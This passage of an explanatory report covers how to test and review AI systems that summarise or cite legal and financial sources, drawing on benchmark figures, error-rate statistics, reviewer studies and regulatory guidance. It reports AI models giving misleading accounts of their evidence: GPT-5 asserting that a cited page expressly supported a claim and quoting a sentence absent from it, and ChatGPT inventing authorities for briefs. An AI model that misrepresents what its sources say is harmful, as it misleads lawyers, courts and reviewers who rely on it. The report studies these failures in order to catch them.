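| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 59.8 | 13.1 | 82.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 11.0 | 82.7 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.5 | 11.6 | 77.0 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 48.5 | 15.6 | 64.0 | 14.6 |
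| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.3 | 7.7 | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 54.0 | 5.4 |

GPT-4o had the highest recall on opinions of all fourteen models, but it wrongly flagged more than a third of the correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely raised a false alarm but missed almost two-thirds of the changed pages. This trade-off is not fixed, since reasoning raised GPT-5.4's recall and slightly lowered its false positive rate. All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

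When GPT-5 missed a changed page, it had usually accepted a passage on the same topic. One citation supported a rule about reading statements in context, but the altered page number led to a passage about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the passage and quoted a sentence about context that was not on the page. In roughly two-thirds of the missed errors, GPT-5 wrote that the page expressly supported the statement, and a reviewer who read only the model's explanation would probably believe it.

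Ordinary text comparison could have flagged many of these errors before a language model checked them. Most of the statements with changed pages quoted the source word for word, and among those that GPT-5 accepted, the quoted text was missing from the page 92 percent of the time.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt, with instructions to look for the quoted words, to judge the cited page rather than the case in general, and not to claim that the page contained words the models couldn't find. Recall on changed pages rose for every model, by 10 to 28 percentage points on opinions, but so did the false positive rate, as the models also flagged more correct citations. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, recall on opinions rose from 59.2 to 77.9 percent and the false positive rate from 11.9 to 36.4 percent.

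### What altered page numbers leave out

Changing a page number is an easy way to create a known citation error, but the new page may also support the statement. Three legal analysts reviewed 23 citations from each collection, and their judgments matched the test's labels 88 percent of the time for opinions and 84 percent for briefs. Some of the model answers counted as misses may therefore have been correct.

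The reported false positive rates may also be too high, because Verma assumed that every original citation was sound. Lawyers made mistakes before language models existed, and Liu and colleagues' checking system found more than ten citation errors in briefs filed before 2022.

A more important limit is that a wrong page number is a milder error than most misrepresentations, because the case still supports the statement and a reader can find the right page nearby. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, by contrast, the lawyers cited a real decision for a principle that appeared nowhere in it. Verma's results don't show whether such an error is easier or harder for a checker to catch than a changed page. They also treat support as yes or no, so they don't measure how well models notice a claim that is slightly stronger than its source.

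### Why another benchmark gives much higher scores

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, report far better results on PARCEL, a benchmark of 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court. A language model wrote the claims in the style of the brief explanations that lawyers put after a citation. A quarter of the claims are supported by the decision, half contradict it and a quarter concern something it doesn't address. Seven models received the full decision with each claim. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97 percent of the claims correctly, and the weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, classified 81 percent.

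PARCEL's results differ from Verma's partly because PARCEL checks for support anywhere in the decision, while Verma checked only the cited page. A true statement with the wrong page number would therefore count as supported in PARCEL.

Half of PARCEL's claims contradict the decision, for example by changing "affirmed" to "reversed", and the models accepted only 4.3 percent of these as supported. They accepted 15.4 percent of the claims that the decision didn't address. A page from elsewhere in the same case is more like this second, harder kind of error, because it usually discusses the same dispute without addressing the specific claim.

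Accuracy also averages easy and hard items, while recall on changed pages covers only the hardest ones. But scoring doesn't explain the whole gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was tested in both studies, accepted about 12 percent of PARCEL's unaddressed claims but 41 percent of the court opinion citations with a changed page.

PARCEL may overstate the performance of the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, because that model also extracted the real examples that guided the writing of the claims. Some of the benchmark's labels are also debatable. One decision mentioned a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law, and the claim described this as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The section does cover that offense, but the benchmark counts the claim as unsupported because the decision never uses those words. In a source-bound task, the strict label is right unless the deployer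 has also supplied the statute.

### Checkers that must find the source themselves

Verma's and PARCEL's models received the source text. Liu and colleagues tested a harder task, in which an agent had to search for the authorities itself. Their dataset of 1,300 excerpts includes invented cases, wrong case names, wrong pages, altered quotations and misrepresented content. With search tools, GPT-5 found 95.2 percent of the altered quotations and 83.2 percent of the misrepresentations, but only 52.8 percent of the wrong pages.

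Missing data partly explains the low figure for pages. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Free databases often lack the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers. GPT-5 also ran out of steps, reaching its limit of 30 in 29.5 percent of the excerpts.

In a dataset where about a quarter of the citations contained an error, GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of the errors, but only 40.8 percent of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, found 62.8 percent of the errors, and 76.1 percent of its flags were correct. In a carefully prepared document with fewer errors, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

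### What a checker finds in 100 citations

Suppose a brief has 100 citations, and 5 of them don't support the claims they follow. At GPT-5.4's rates for court opinions, the checker would catch about 3 of the 5 (5 × 0.598) and miss about 2. It would also wrongly flag about 12 of the 95 correct citations (95 × 0.131). The table compares these results with those for the stricter prompt and for Claude Opus 4.6 under the ordinary prompt.

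| Per 100 citations, 5 of them unsupported | GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | The same model with the stricter prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 59.8% | 73.2% | 36.5% |
| False positive rate | 13.1% | 19.5% | 4.1% |
| Errors caught | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Errors missed | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| False alarms | 12.4 | 18.5 | 3.9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 19% | 16% | 32% |

A lawyer using GPT-5.4 would look up about 15 flagged citations and find 3 errors, while a lawyer using Claude Opus 4.6 would look up about 6 and find 2. Compared with Opus, GPT-5.4 requires about seven more needless lookups for each additional error caught. That is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about seven times as much harm as a needless lookup.

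Neither checker makes the citations it accepts safe to rely on. Bad citations make up 5 percent of the total before the check, 2.4 percent of those GPT-5.4 accepts, and 3.4 percent of those Opus accepts. If each checker's misses are independent, GPT-5.4 has an 8 percent chance of catching all five errors, and Opus has less than a 1 percent chance.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many of the draft's citations are bad. If 20 of the 100 citations were bad, GPT-5.4 would flag about 12 of them and about 10 good ones, so more than half of its flags would be correct. These figures assume that real errors are as hard to detect as changed page numbers.

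### A checking procedure

The cheap and certain checks should come first, so that models and people spend their time on what software can't settle.

1. Restrict the search to the documents that the task concerns, and display each document's name and date beside every passage. A check against the cited passage won't reveal that it came from the wrong agreement.
2. Require a passage or page number for every claim. Split any sentence that makes several claims, and delete claims that have no citation or send them back to the model.
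3. Look up every authority and match its name, number, court and year to a single entry. If one database has no entry, try another before treating the source as invented.
4. Compare every quotation with the cited page. If the words appear on another page, correct the number. If they appear nowhere, remove the claim or find new support for it. Don't just delete the quotation marks, as the lawyers in *Leiske v. Kidd* did.
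5. Give a model each claim with only the cited passage, and ask it to copy the words that support the claim or answer that there are none. Have software confirm that the copied words are in the passage. This exposes invented evidence of the kind GPT-5 produced, but the model may still copy real words that don't support the claim.
6. For each claim that fails, give the model the whole document. If it finds support elsewhere, a person should confirm it and correct the citation. Otherwise, remove the claim or weaken it to match the source.
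7. Confirm that the authority still applies. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) lists the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the case among the things that determine whether a decision supports a legal claim. CourtListener doesn't show whether a precedent is still good law, so this step needs another source.
8. Have a qualified person read the cited passage for every claim that the filing or decision depends on, including the claims that the model accepted.

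## Testing a system before it is used

Citation checks cover one document at a time. Before anyone relies on a system, the deployer also needs to know how often it makes errors and what kinds. The testing procedure has six steps.

1. Collect documents of the kind the system will handle, including scans, amendments and badly drafted ones. Keep some of them away from the people who write the prompt, because a prompt can end up fitting only the documents its writers practised on.
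2. Write the questions that users will ask, and add some that the documents cannot answer.
3. Run the system as people will use it, with the same model version, prompt, form and search settings.
4. Split each output into claims, and label each claim as supported, contradicted or not found in the source.
5. Have people check a random sample of the claims under each label.
6. Repeat the test after every change of model.

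The easiest way to write an unanswerable question is to remove the answer from a real document. In the loan example, a tester could delete the words "tested each fiscal quarter" from a copy of the agreement and ask how often the lenders test the ratio. "Quarterly" would then be wrong, even though it is correct for the original. Asking the same question about the original shows whether the system also enters "not stated" when the answer is there. Multi-part questions also need a part that the document doesn't answer, since a model may invent an answer to complete the set. Pawar and colleagues wrote such questions about regulatory filings, deliberately making the final part unanswerable.

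### Labelling the claims

In the loan example, the sentence "The ratio has climbed to 3.42 because of the spring acquisition" contains three claims, only one of which is supported.

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| The ratio is 3.42 | Supported |
| The ratio has risen | Not found |
| The acquisition caused the rise | Not found |
| The agreement prohibits any ratio above 3.50, with no exceptions | Contradicted |

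Most extra interpretation falls under "not found". For each claim in that category, the tester should record whether the task asked for it, since a requested opinion is not an error, and whether it gives a cause, a comparison, a characterisation or advice.

Labels can't reveal everything the system left out. If an output omits the covenant altogether, every remaining claim may still be supported, so the tester also has to check each output against the deployer's list of required facts.

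The error rate depends on how the tester splits the text into claims. A system that adds many simple, true claims lowers its rate without making fewer errors. A tester comparing systems should therefore split all their output the same way. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used one prompt to split the output of all the systems they compared in *FinGround*, a study of a tool that checks answers about financial filings.

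Audits should check the claims labeled "supported" as well as the reported errors. Suppose a test produces 10,000 claims, and the checking software labels 8,000 of them supported and 150 contradicted. If 2 percent of the "supported" labels are wrong, the software has missed 160 unsupported claims, more than the 150 it labeled contradicted.

### Errors per claim and errors per document

A low error rate per claim can still leave errors in a large share of documents. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Gong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos covering 30 large companies over 12 quarters. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 (through OpenAI's Codex), Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-flash. For each memo, the agent received the company's official documents for that quarter, with instructions to use no outside information and no causal language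 that the documents did not explicitly support.

The researchers split the memos into 77,272 claims and used software to compare each one with the same documents. The documents contradicted only 1.17 to 1.77 percent of the claims, depending on the agent, but 37 to 41 percent of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

A simple formula shows why the second figure is so much higher. If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, it has a probability 1 − *p* of being right. If errors are independent, all *n* claims in a memo are right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so:

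probability of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For Codex, *p* was 0.0177 and *n* averaged 63.2, which gives 1 − 0.9823^63.2, or about 68 percent.

| | Codex | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per memo | 63.2 | 48.4 |
| Claims contradicted by the documents | 1.77% | 1.17% |
| Memos with at least one, predicted by the formula | 68% | 43% |
| Memos with at least one, observed | 37% | 40% |
| Contradicted claims per affected memo | about 3.0 | about 1.4 |

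The prediction is close for DeepSeek but far too high for Codex, because Codex's errors clustered in fewer memos. One Codex memo, on Home Depot, had 7 contradicted claims out of 47. Two gave the same wrong figure for sales per square foot, and others repeated that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, although its press release reported growth of 0.8 percent. The formula treats each repetition as a separate chance of error, even though repeats of a claim come from the same mistake.

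Codex therefore had the highest error rate per claim and the lowest per memo, so which system looks best can depend on the measure. A deployer should report both the error rate per memo, which matters more to a reader who relies on the whole memo, and the number of errors, which matters more to whoever has to correct them.

The formula is still useful for setting a target. If a memo has 50 claims and errors are independent, keeping 95 percent of memos free of errors requires an error rate of about 0.1 percent per claim. The target would be easier to meet if errors clustered in the same memos, but nobody can know by how much before testing.

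### What the memo study did not count

The contradiction rate misses most extra interpretation, because a source rarely contradicts an invented cause or an unrequested opinion. In the memo study, a further 5 to 11 percent of claims could be neither confirmed nor contradicted, and Gong and colleagues did not count them as errors. "The borrower is close to default" could fall into that group, or it could be left out of the count, because the study excluded interpretive judgments as "not applicable". Eleven of the 47 Home Depot claims got that label, including the memo's overall verdict of "constructive". The prompt had asked for a verdict, but the software would have treated an unrequested one the same way.

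Guo and colleagues instead counted unverifiable claims as errors, arguing that treating them as supported would confuse a lack of evidence with agreement. Their rule suits source-bound tasks better, but it also counts accurate claims as errors when the checker fails to find the evidence. The 5 to 11 percent is therefore not a rate of extra interpretation, and a person has to read a sample of those claims to find out how many are additions and how many are failed searches.

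The Home Depot memo also contains an apparent error that the software did not count. Under the heading for the latest quarter, it gives sales of $52.8 billion for building materials, $51.8 billion for decor and $48.6 billion for hardlines. These add up to $153.2 billion, nearly four times the memo's total of $39.7 billion for the quarter, so they are probably annual figures. The software labelled all three claims "partially verified" because one of the two numbers in each claim matched the documents.

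The software also marked some accurate claims as "refuted". Gong and colleagues give the example of it comparing a quarterly figure with full-year evidence. People audited 200 of the "refuted" labels and confirmed 188. The paper's first version, dated 4 November 2026, leaves the results of the audit of "verified" labels blank. Without them, nobody can tell how many errors the software accepted, and the true rates could be higher than the published ones.

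### How far a model can act as judge

Having people label 77,272 claims is expensive, so many testers use a second language model as the judge. Ordinary software can do better at checking numbers. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) presents a checker that takes figures from the machine-readable data in company filings and determines the right calculation without looking at the model's answer. A logic program then tests whether the answer fits. If a figure or formula is missing, the checker gives no verdict.

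Qwen3-30B answered 600 questions. A model judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones, while VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones. But VeriFin can't check characterisations or claims about causes, and it needs filings whose figures carry standard tags, which private loan agreements don't have.

Some model judges flag almost everything. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) asked models whether sets of financial statements contained inconsistencies. The test had 43 clean sets and 62 with a planted error. In nine of 14 complete runs, the model flagged 95 to 100 percent of the clean sets. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged every clean set.

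Panda examined GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that 39 pointed to real differences between figures that had innocent explanations. In Cisco's statements, for example, the listed current assets added up to $18.2 billion but the stated total was $35.0 billion, because the simplified statements left out some items. The prompt's checklist of subtotals may have encouraged the model to flag such differences as errors, so a different prompt could give a much lower false-alarm rate. A deployer should test any judge on clean documents before trusting its flags.

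Judges also do worse on subtle errors. Guo and colleagues' detector, a small model trained on GPT-4o's labels, caught 90.2 percent of false or unsupported claims overall. It caught only 71.4 percent of wrong numbers that were within 5 percent of the right one, which would include a ratio of 3.42 reported as 3.50.

The design of a test can make a judge look better than it is. Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 of Panda's planted errors, but some of the altered figures had decimals in statements that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded them, the model found 79 percent.

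Chen and colleagues' original detector missed a quarter of the unsupported inferences. A new prompt raised its accuracy from 80.2 to 95.6 percent, but the new detector also received the correct answer for comparison, which nobody has in real use. About 89 percent of the test answers were false, so flagging every answer would have been more accurate than using the original detector.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly and looking for disagreement among its answers is not a reliable substitute for a judge. Pawar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question. In their set of financial summaries, when the model had made something up, all ten answers had the same meaning 99 percent of the time. Raising the allowed false alarm rate from 5 to 15 percent barely increased the number of errors that the detectors they tested caught on that set.

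### Correcting a judge's score

A judge's raw count of errors is biased even if its mistakes are few. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction that uses a sample of claims labelled by people. In terms of the judge's recall and false positive rate, it is:

true error rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

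Suppose 2 percent of claims are wrong, and the judge has a recall of 70 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent. It flags (0.02 × 0.70) + (0.98 × 0.10) = 11.2 percent of claims, more than five times the true rate. The formula recovers the true rate, since (0.112 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.02.

When errors are rare, a small mistake in the estimated false positive rate can change the corrected error rate a lot. If the tester's sample gives a false positive rate of 9 percent instead of 10, the corrected error rate is 3.6 percent; at 11 percent, it is 0.3 percent. To get the corrected rate to within one percentage point, people would have to label more than 9,000 correct claims. If they checked a random sample of the system's own claims instead, about 750 would be enough.

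*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using one model to judge another's answers reduces the number of human labels needed, compared with checking a random sample directly. The test used exam questions with known answers. Each of eight models judged the other seven, which gave 56 pairs. Using the judge would have required fewer human labels in only six pairs, and in none on a second benchmark that included images. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking a random sample. When most answers are right, a judge can be accurate overall by accepting nearly everything.

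Claims about a contract pose the same statistical problem as exam questions. A model judge is useful for finding claims that a person should read, and for quick comparisons while a team is changing the prompt. But the team should decide whether to release a system using an error rate from claims that people have checked.

### How many cases a test needs

A system that makes no errors in a test may still make them in use. If it gets 1 percent of cases wrong, the chance that it gets 300 independent cases all right is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. An error rate of about 1 percent is therefore still plausible after 300 cases without an error. More generally, the highest plausible error rate after a test with no errors is about 3 divided by the number of cases.

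Small tests give only rough estimates of error rates. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms on Panda's 43 clean statements, but its true rate could be as high as 8.2 percent by the method Panda used. Audits of labels have the same limit. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity tests, people confirmed 46 of 50 automatic decisions, or 92 percent, with a plausible range of 81 to 97 percent.

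The table gives the number of independent documents needed to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the share of bad documents is below a given limit.

| Bad documents found in the test | Limit of 10 percent | Limit of 4 percent | Limit of 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 74 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 117 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 156 | 628 |

The cases have to be independent. Claims in the same memo may not be, because one mistake can spread through a document, as the Home Depot memo shows. It is safer to count six memos with 50 claims each as six cases rather than 300, and to count a group of nearly identical loan agreements as fewer cases than there are agreements.

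The sample should also match the real mix of work. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and estimated its accuracy from 200 human labels. The estimate was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when they took the same number of answers from each group, and by 2.5 points when they took more from larger groups. A deployer who tests extra scans or amended agreements because they are riskier should weight the results to match those documents' normal share of the work before calculating an overall rate.

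### Testing again after a change

A new model version, prompt, form, search index or reasoning setting can change the number and type of errors, so earlier test results no longer apply. Where the provider allows it, the deployer should lock the model version so that an update can't take effect before it has been tested.

The judge also needs a new check, even if nobody has changed it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well the same judge separated right from wrong answers by two different models. The measure, recall minus the false positive rate, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of human labels can reverse a comparison, and in one of Fiedler's cases it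 ranked the worse model first with high confidence.

For a fair comparison, the old and new versions should answer the same questions about the same documents. The tester should also add new documents each time, since the team will have adjusted its prompt to the old ones. Running the system again usually costs less than checking its output. Gong and colleagues estimate that generating 360 memos cost between $16 and $543, depending on the model. Checking the roughly 17,000 to 23,000 claims in those memos by hand would cost far more, so a retest will normally rely on a random sample.

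### Setting the release threshold

The deployer should decide how many errors are acceptable before seeing the results. A simple rule compares what the system saves on each document with what a bad document costs:

highest acceptable share of bad documents = saving per document ÷ cost of a bad document

Suppose a memo system saves $200 of an analyst's time per memo, and a memo with a false claim costs the firm $5,000 on average. The system then saves money only if fewer than 4 percent of its memos (200 ÷ 5,000) contain a false claim. With these invented figures, a system with false claims in 37 percent of its memos would cost the firm $1,850 per memo to save $200. If analysts working alone also produce some memos with false claims, the 4 percent limit applies to the increase over their rate.

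An average hides large differences in the harm that errors can do. Repeating a slightly wrong sales figure may do no harm, while leaving out the lenders' power to lift a cap could change a decision. A percentage alone can't distinguish between these errors. Panda cites guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission that no numerical threshold can settle whether a misstatement in financial accounts is material. The deployer should therefore set separate limits for contradicted claims, unrequested additions, missing facts and false "not stated" entries, based on the harm each could do in that task.

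The limit then determines the size of the test. Showing that fewer than 4 percent of memos are bad takes 74 memos with no bad ones, or 117 with at most one. The deployer has to choose one plan in advance. Adding memos after a failure until the numbers look acceptable, or running new samples until one passes, invalidates the stated confidence.

A system that fails its test may still be good enough for part of the work. If its errors are mostly invented causes and trends, the deployer can remove comparisons from the task, keep the extraction of figures and clauses, and test the narrower system on new documents.

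## Human review, records and correction

Even a system that passes its tests will make some errors in use, so a person has to check its output before anyone relies on it. A signature identifies who accepts responsibility for a document, but it doesn't show that they opened any of the sources.

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case in Kansas, five lawyers signed two briefs containing authorities that ChatGPT had invented or misdescribed. One of the five, David Cooper, read both briefs in full on the day they were due. He didn't look up any of the quotations or citations because none caught his attention. The false authorities closely fitted the argument, and nothing in the text showed that they were false.

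### What a reviewer has to do

The first three steps apply to each claim, and the last two to the whole document.

1. Open the source at the cited passage and read the text around it, including any definitions and exceptions.
2. Find the words that justify every adjective, cause and comparison. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, give the example of a summary that valued a "life insurance policy" at $10 million. The deposition (a witness's sworn testimony before trial) supported the amount but did not specify life insurance.
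3. Ask who said it. One of the *Lexos* briefs attributed a quotation to a federal appeals court, but the words came from a Supreme Court decision. The statement of law was right and the source was wrong.
4. Compare the document with the deployer's list of required facts, to catch omissions.
5. Check the final version. Midwest Frontier AI quotes a lawyer's memorandum of February 2026 about a brief that AI had helped to fit a word limit. The AI had changed the text, and the lawyer did not notice before filing. Software that compares the two versions would have marked every change.

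In the loan example, the reviewer should delete "close to default" or ask a credit officer about it. If the officer agrees, the memo can include the phrase as an opinion attributed to the officer by name.

### How automation bias affects checking

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how this bias varies with the evidence a reviewer sees. They asked 162 members of the public to judge AI-generated answers about three short science articles. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

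| | Full article | Matching paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgments (percent) | 85.7 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| Answers accepted (percent) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 86.5 |
| Wrong answers caught (percent, estimated) | 74 | 81 | 40 |

The last row is calculated from the two rows above it and the share of wrong answers. People who read an explanation were the fastest but caught only about two in five wrong answers. This is hard to see from their overall accuracy, because someone who accepted every answer would still have been right 70 percent of the time.

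The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so it produced justifications for some false ones. An explanation that weighed both sides might do less harm. The type of evidence made no difference to accuracy on single facts, such as where a study took place, but on lists and summaries, people who read the explanation were less accurate than those who had the full article. Extra interpretation is also more likely in lists and summaries.

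Professionals are also prone to automation bias. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a model's help. The help raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct advice 77 percent of the time when it had a supporting citation and 34 percent when it did not. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35 percent of the time when it had a citation and 92 percent when it did not. The cited and uncited answers may have differed in other ways, so citations may not explain the whole gap.

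The experiment closest to official work concerns default judgments, which a court can grant when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County to build an assistant that checks debt collection cases against seven legal requirements. A model first extracts quotations and tables from the case file. Software then looks for them in the original documents and discards any it can't find. The model writes a recommendation only after this check.

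After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 25.9 percent. Students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 requests for more than the original complaint allowed, while those without it caught 11. For defects serious enough to block a judgment, the assistant raised the number caught only from 8 of 11 to 9. Some students accepted wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students got right, but assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

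### What helps people find errors

Reviewers tend to do better when software finds the evidence and leaves the decision to them. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026), a tool split summaries into claims and linked each claim to its evidence. Users checked summaries faster and more accurately with it than with a simpler display that also gave access to the sources. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI highlighting, AI summaries or no help. Highlighting cut the time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, but summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

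If a system has to discuss possible answers, it can set out evidence for and against each one instead of defending its own choice. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested an "evaluative" design of this kind with people deciding which legal provision applied to illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, people using the evaluative design chose correctly 28 percentage points more often than people who saw conventional explanations.

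Reviewers also need to know how often the system is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the effect of telling them, but it used language models as the reviewers, so its figures are only a rough guide to human behaviour. Some reviewers were told that the drafting system had an error rate of 3 percent, when the true rate was 30 percent. They looked nothing up in 29 of their 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of the briefs. Reviewers who were told the true rate always looked something up, and no wrong figure reached the client. A deployer should therefore give reviewers the error rate from its own tests, not a vendor's general claim.

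It should also decide in advance which claims need checking. In *VizCopilot* (2025), a study of workplace chatbots, people checked answers less when a question felt simple, though it often wasn't.

### Trials with legal work

Farzi and colleagues built a prototype for checking deposition summaries, using nine transcripts that averaged about 3,760 lines. A model lists the facts in the transcript, with page and line numbers, and marks each as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary. It also flags statements in the summary that their citations don't fully support, such as the one about the "life insurance policy". The user can click through to the testimony, and only the user edits the summary.

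The researchers did not test the prototype with users, so nobody knows how much time it saves or how many errors it helps people find. The list of facts also comes from a model, so if the model overlooks an admission by the witness, the prototype won't report it as missing from the summary.

LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports a survey of 72 lawyers who use AI. Thirty-five percent said that easier verification would do most to increase their use, compared with 21 percent who said greater accuracy would.

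Most trials of AI in legal work measure drafting rather than checking. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, reported the first randomised trial, in which GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering*, by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), tested two newer tools on 127 students. The reasoning model o1-preview deepened their analysis, and Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, did not increase the number of hallucinations.

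In a later trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students used AI to revise a legal memo. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that weaker memos improved but stronger ones got worse. A lawyer who uses AI to polish a good draft should check it again afterwards. All three trials used students, who may work differently from lawyers with clients and deadlines.

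### A time budget for review

AI saves time overall only if review and correction take less time than it saves on drafting. The investment memos that Gong and colleagues tested averaged 48 to 63 claims, depending on the system. Suppose AI saves an analyst 180 minutes of drafting on a memo with 50 claims, and correcting the errors found in review takes 20 minutes.

| Time per claim | Situation | Minutes to check 50 claims | Minutes saved overall |
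|---|---|---|---|
| 33 seconds | Short article, matching paragraphs shown | 28 | 132 |
| 46 seconds | Short article, full text | 38 | 122 |
| 2 minutes | Contract or company filing (assumed) | 100 | 60 |
| 4 minutes | Clause that depends on other clauses (assumed) | 200 | −40 |

With these figures, the saving disappears once checking takes more than 3.2 minutes per claim ((180 − 20) ÷ 50). A professional checking a long contract will probably need more time than that. The 180 and 20 minute figures come from the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

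Short tasks leave even less time for review. Lawyers in the contract drafting study took nearly 13 minutes per task, while AI tools took seconds. If each claim takes two minutes to check, checking a draft with seven claims takes longer than the lawyers took to write one. *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, an Insurance Thought Leadership article that shares an author with *AI-Powered Lawyering*, says that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has often been the slower option.

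Skipping checks can create more work than it saves. In *Counting the Bandages*, the reviewers who received the false error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft. The experiment counted each wrong figure that reached the client as 600 minutes of work, so the errors they missed added an average of 135 minutes per draft (0.225 × 600). Skipping the checks would have saved time overall only if a wrong figure added less than about 95 minutes of work.

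If there isn't time to check everything, the reviewer should check every claim that a decision depends on and a random sample of the rest. The document should state which claims nobody checked. The deployer should also time the work with and without AI instead of asking staff how much time they saved. *Counting the Bandages* cites a study by the research organisation METR in which software developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

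### What the rules require

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. It is guidance, and each state's own rules bind its lawyers. Under the opinion, lawyers should understand the risks, verify the output and supervise how others use the tools. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on permitted use. Supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that staff follow their professional duties, and must ensure that staff are trained in the ethical and practical use of the tools.

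Some courts require a sworn statement about AI use. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc*, Will (2025) considered a motion that Daniel An filed without a lawyer. The motion cited real Delaware decisions for principles and quotations they did not contain. Will searched a database of state and federal cases for two of the quotations and found them only in An's motion.

An replied that some of the quotations were paraphrases and that the cases were still "directly relevant and on point". Will wrote that she would have been inclined to let An refile the motion if he had been forthright. Instead, she denied it with prejudice, which barred him from refiling it.

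She also issued an *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* (Will, 2025). Whenever An used generative AI for a later filing in the case, he had to swear to four things:

- that he had used it
- which tool he had used
- which pages, paragraphs or sections it had created
- that a person had reviewed that text for accuracy and completeness, including whether each authority supported the proposition

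The order applied only to An, but the fourth statement is a useful model for other certificates because it covers misrepresentation as well as fabrication. Someone could still sign it without opening any of the decisions, but the sworn statement would then be false too. Requiring the certificate therefore makes carelessness riskier, but a signature doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the decisions.

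For US brokerage firms, the main guidance is FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report. FINRA's Rule 3110 already requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business, whatever technology it uses. The chapter adds practices that firms "may want to consider", including formal approval of new uses, testing for accuracy, and regular human checks of outputs for errors. It lists summarising and extracting information as the most common use of generative AI among member firms. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that the advice on monitoring is much more specific than in the previous edition.

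FINRA has since published its 2027 oversight report. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that a quarter of member firms now say they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. For AI agents, which can carry out several steps with little human involvement, the FINRA report suggests detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut them down. Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reports that few firms have adopted clear policies on human oversight.

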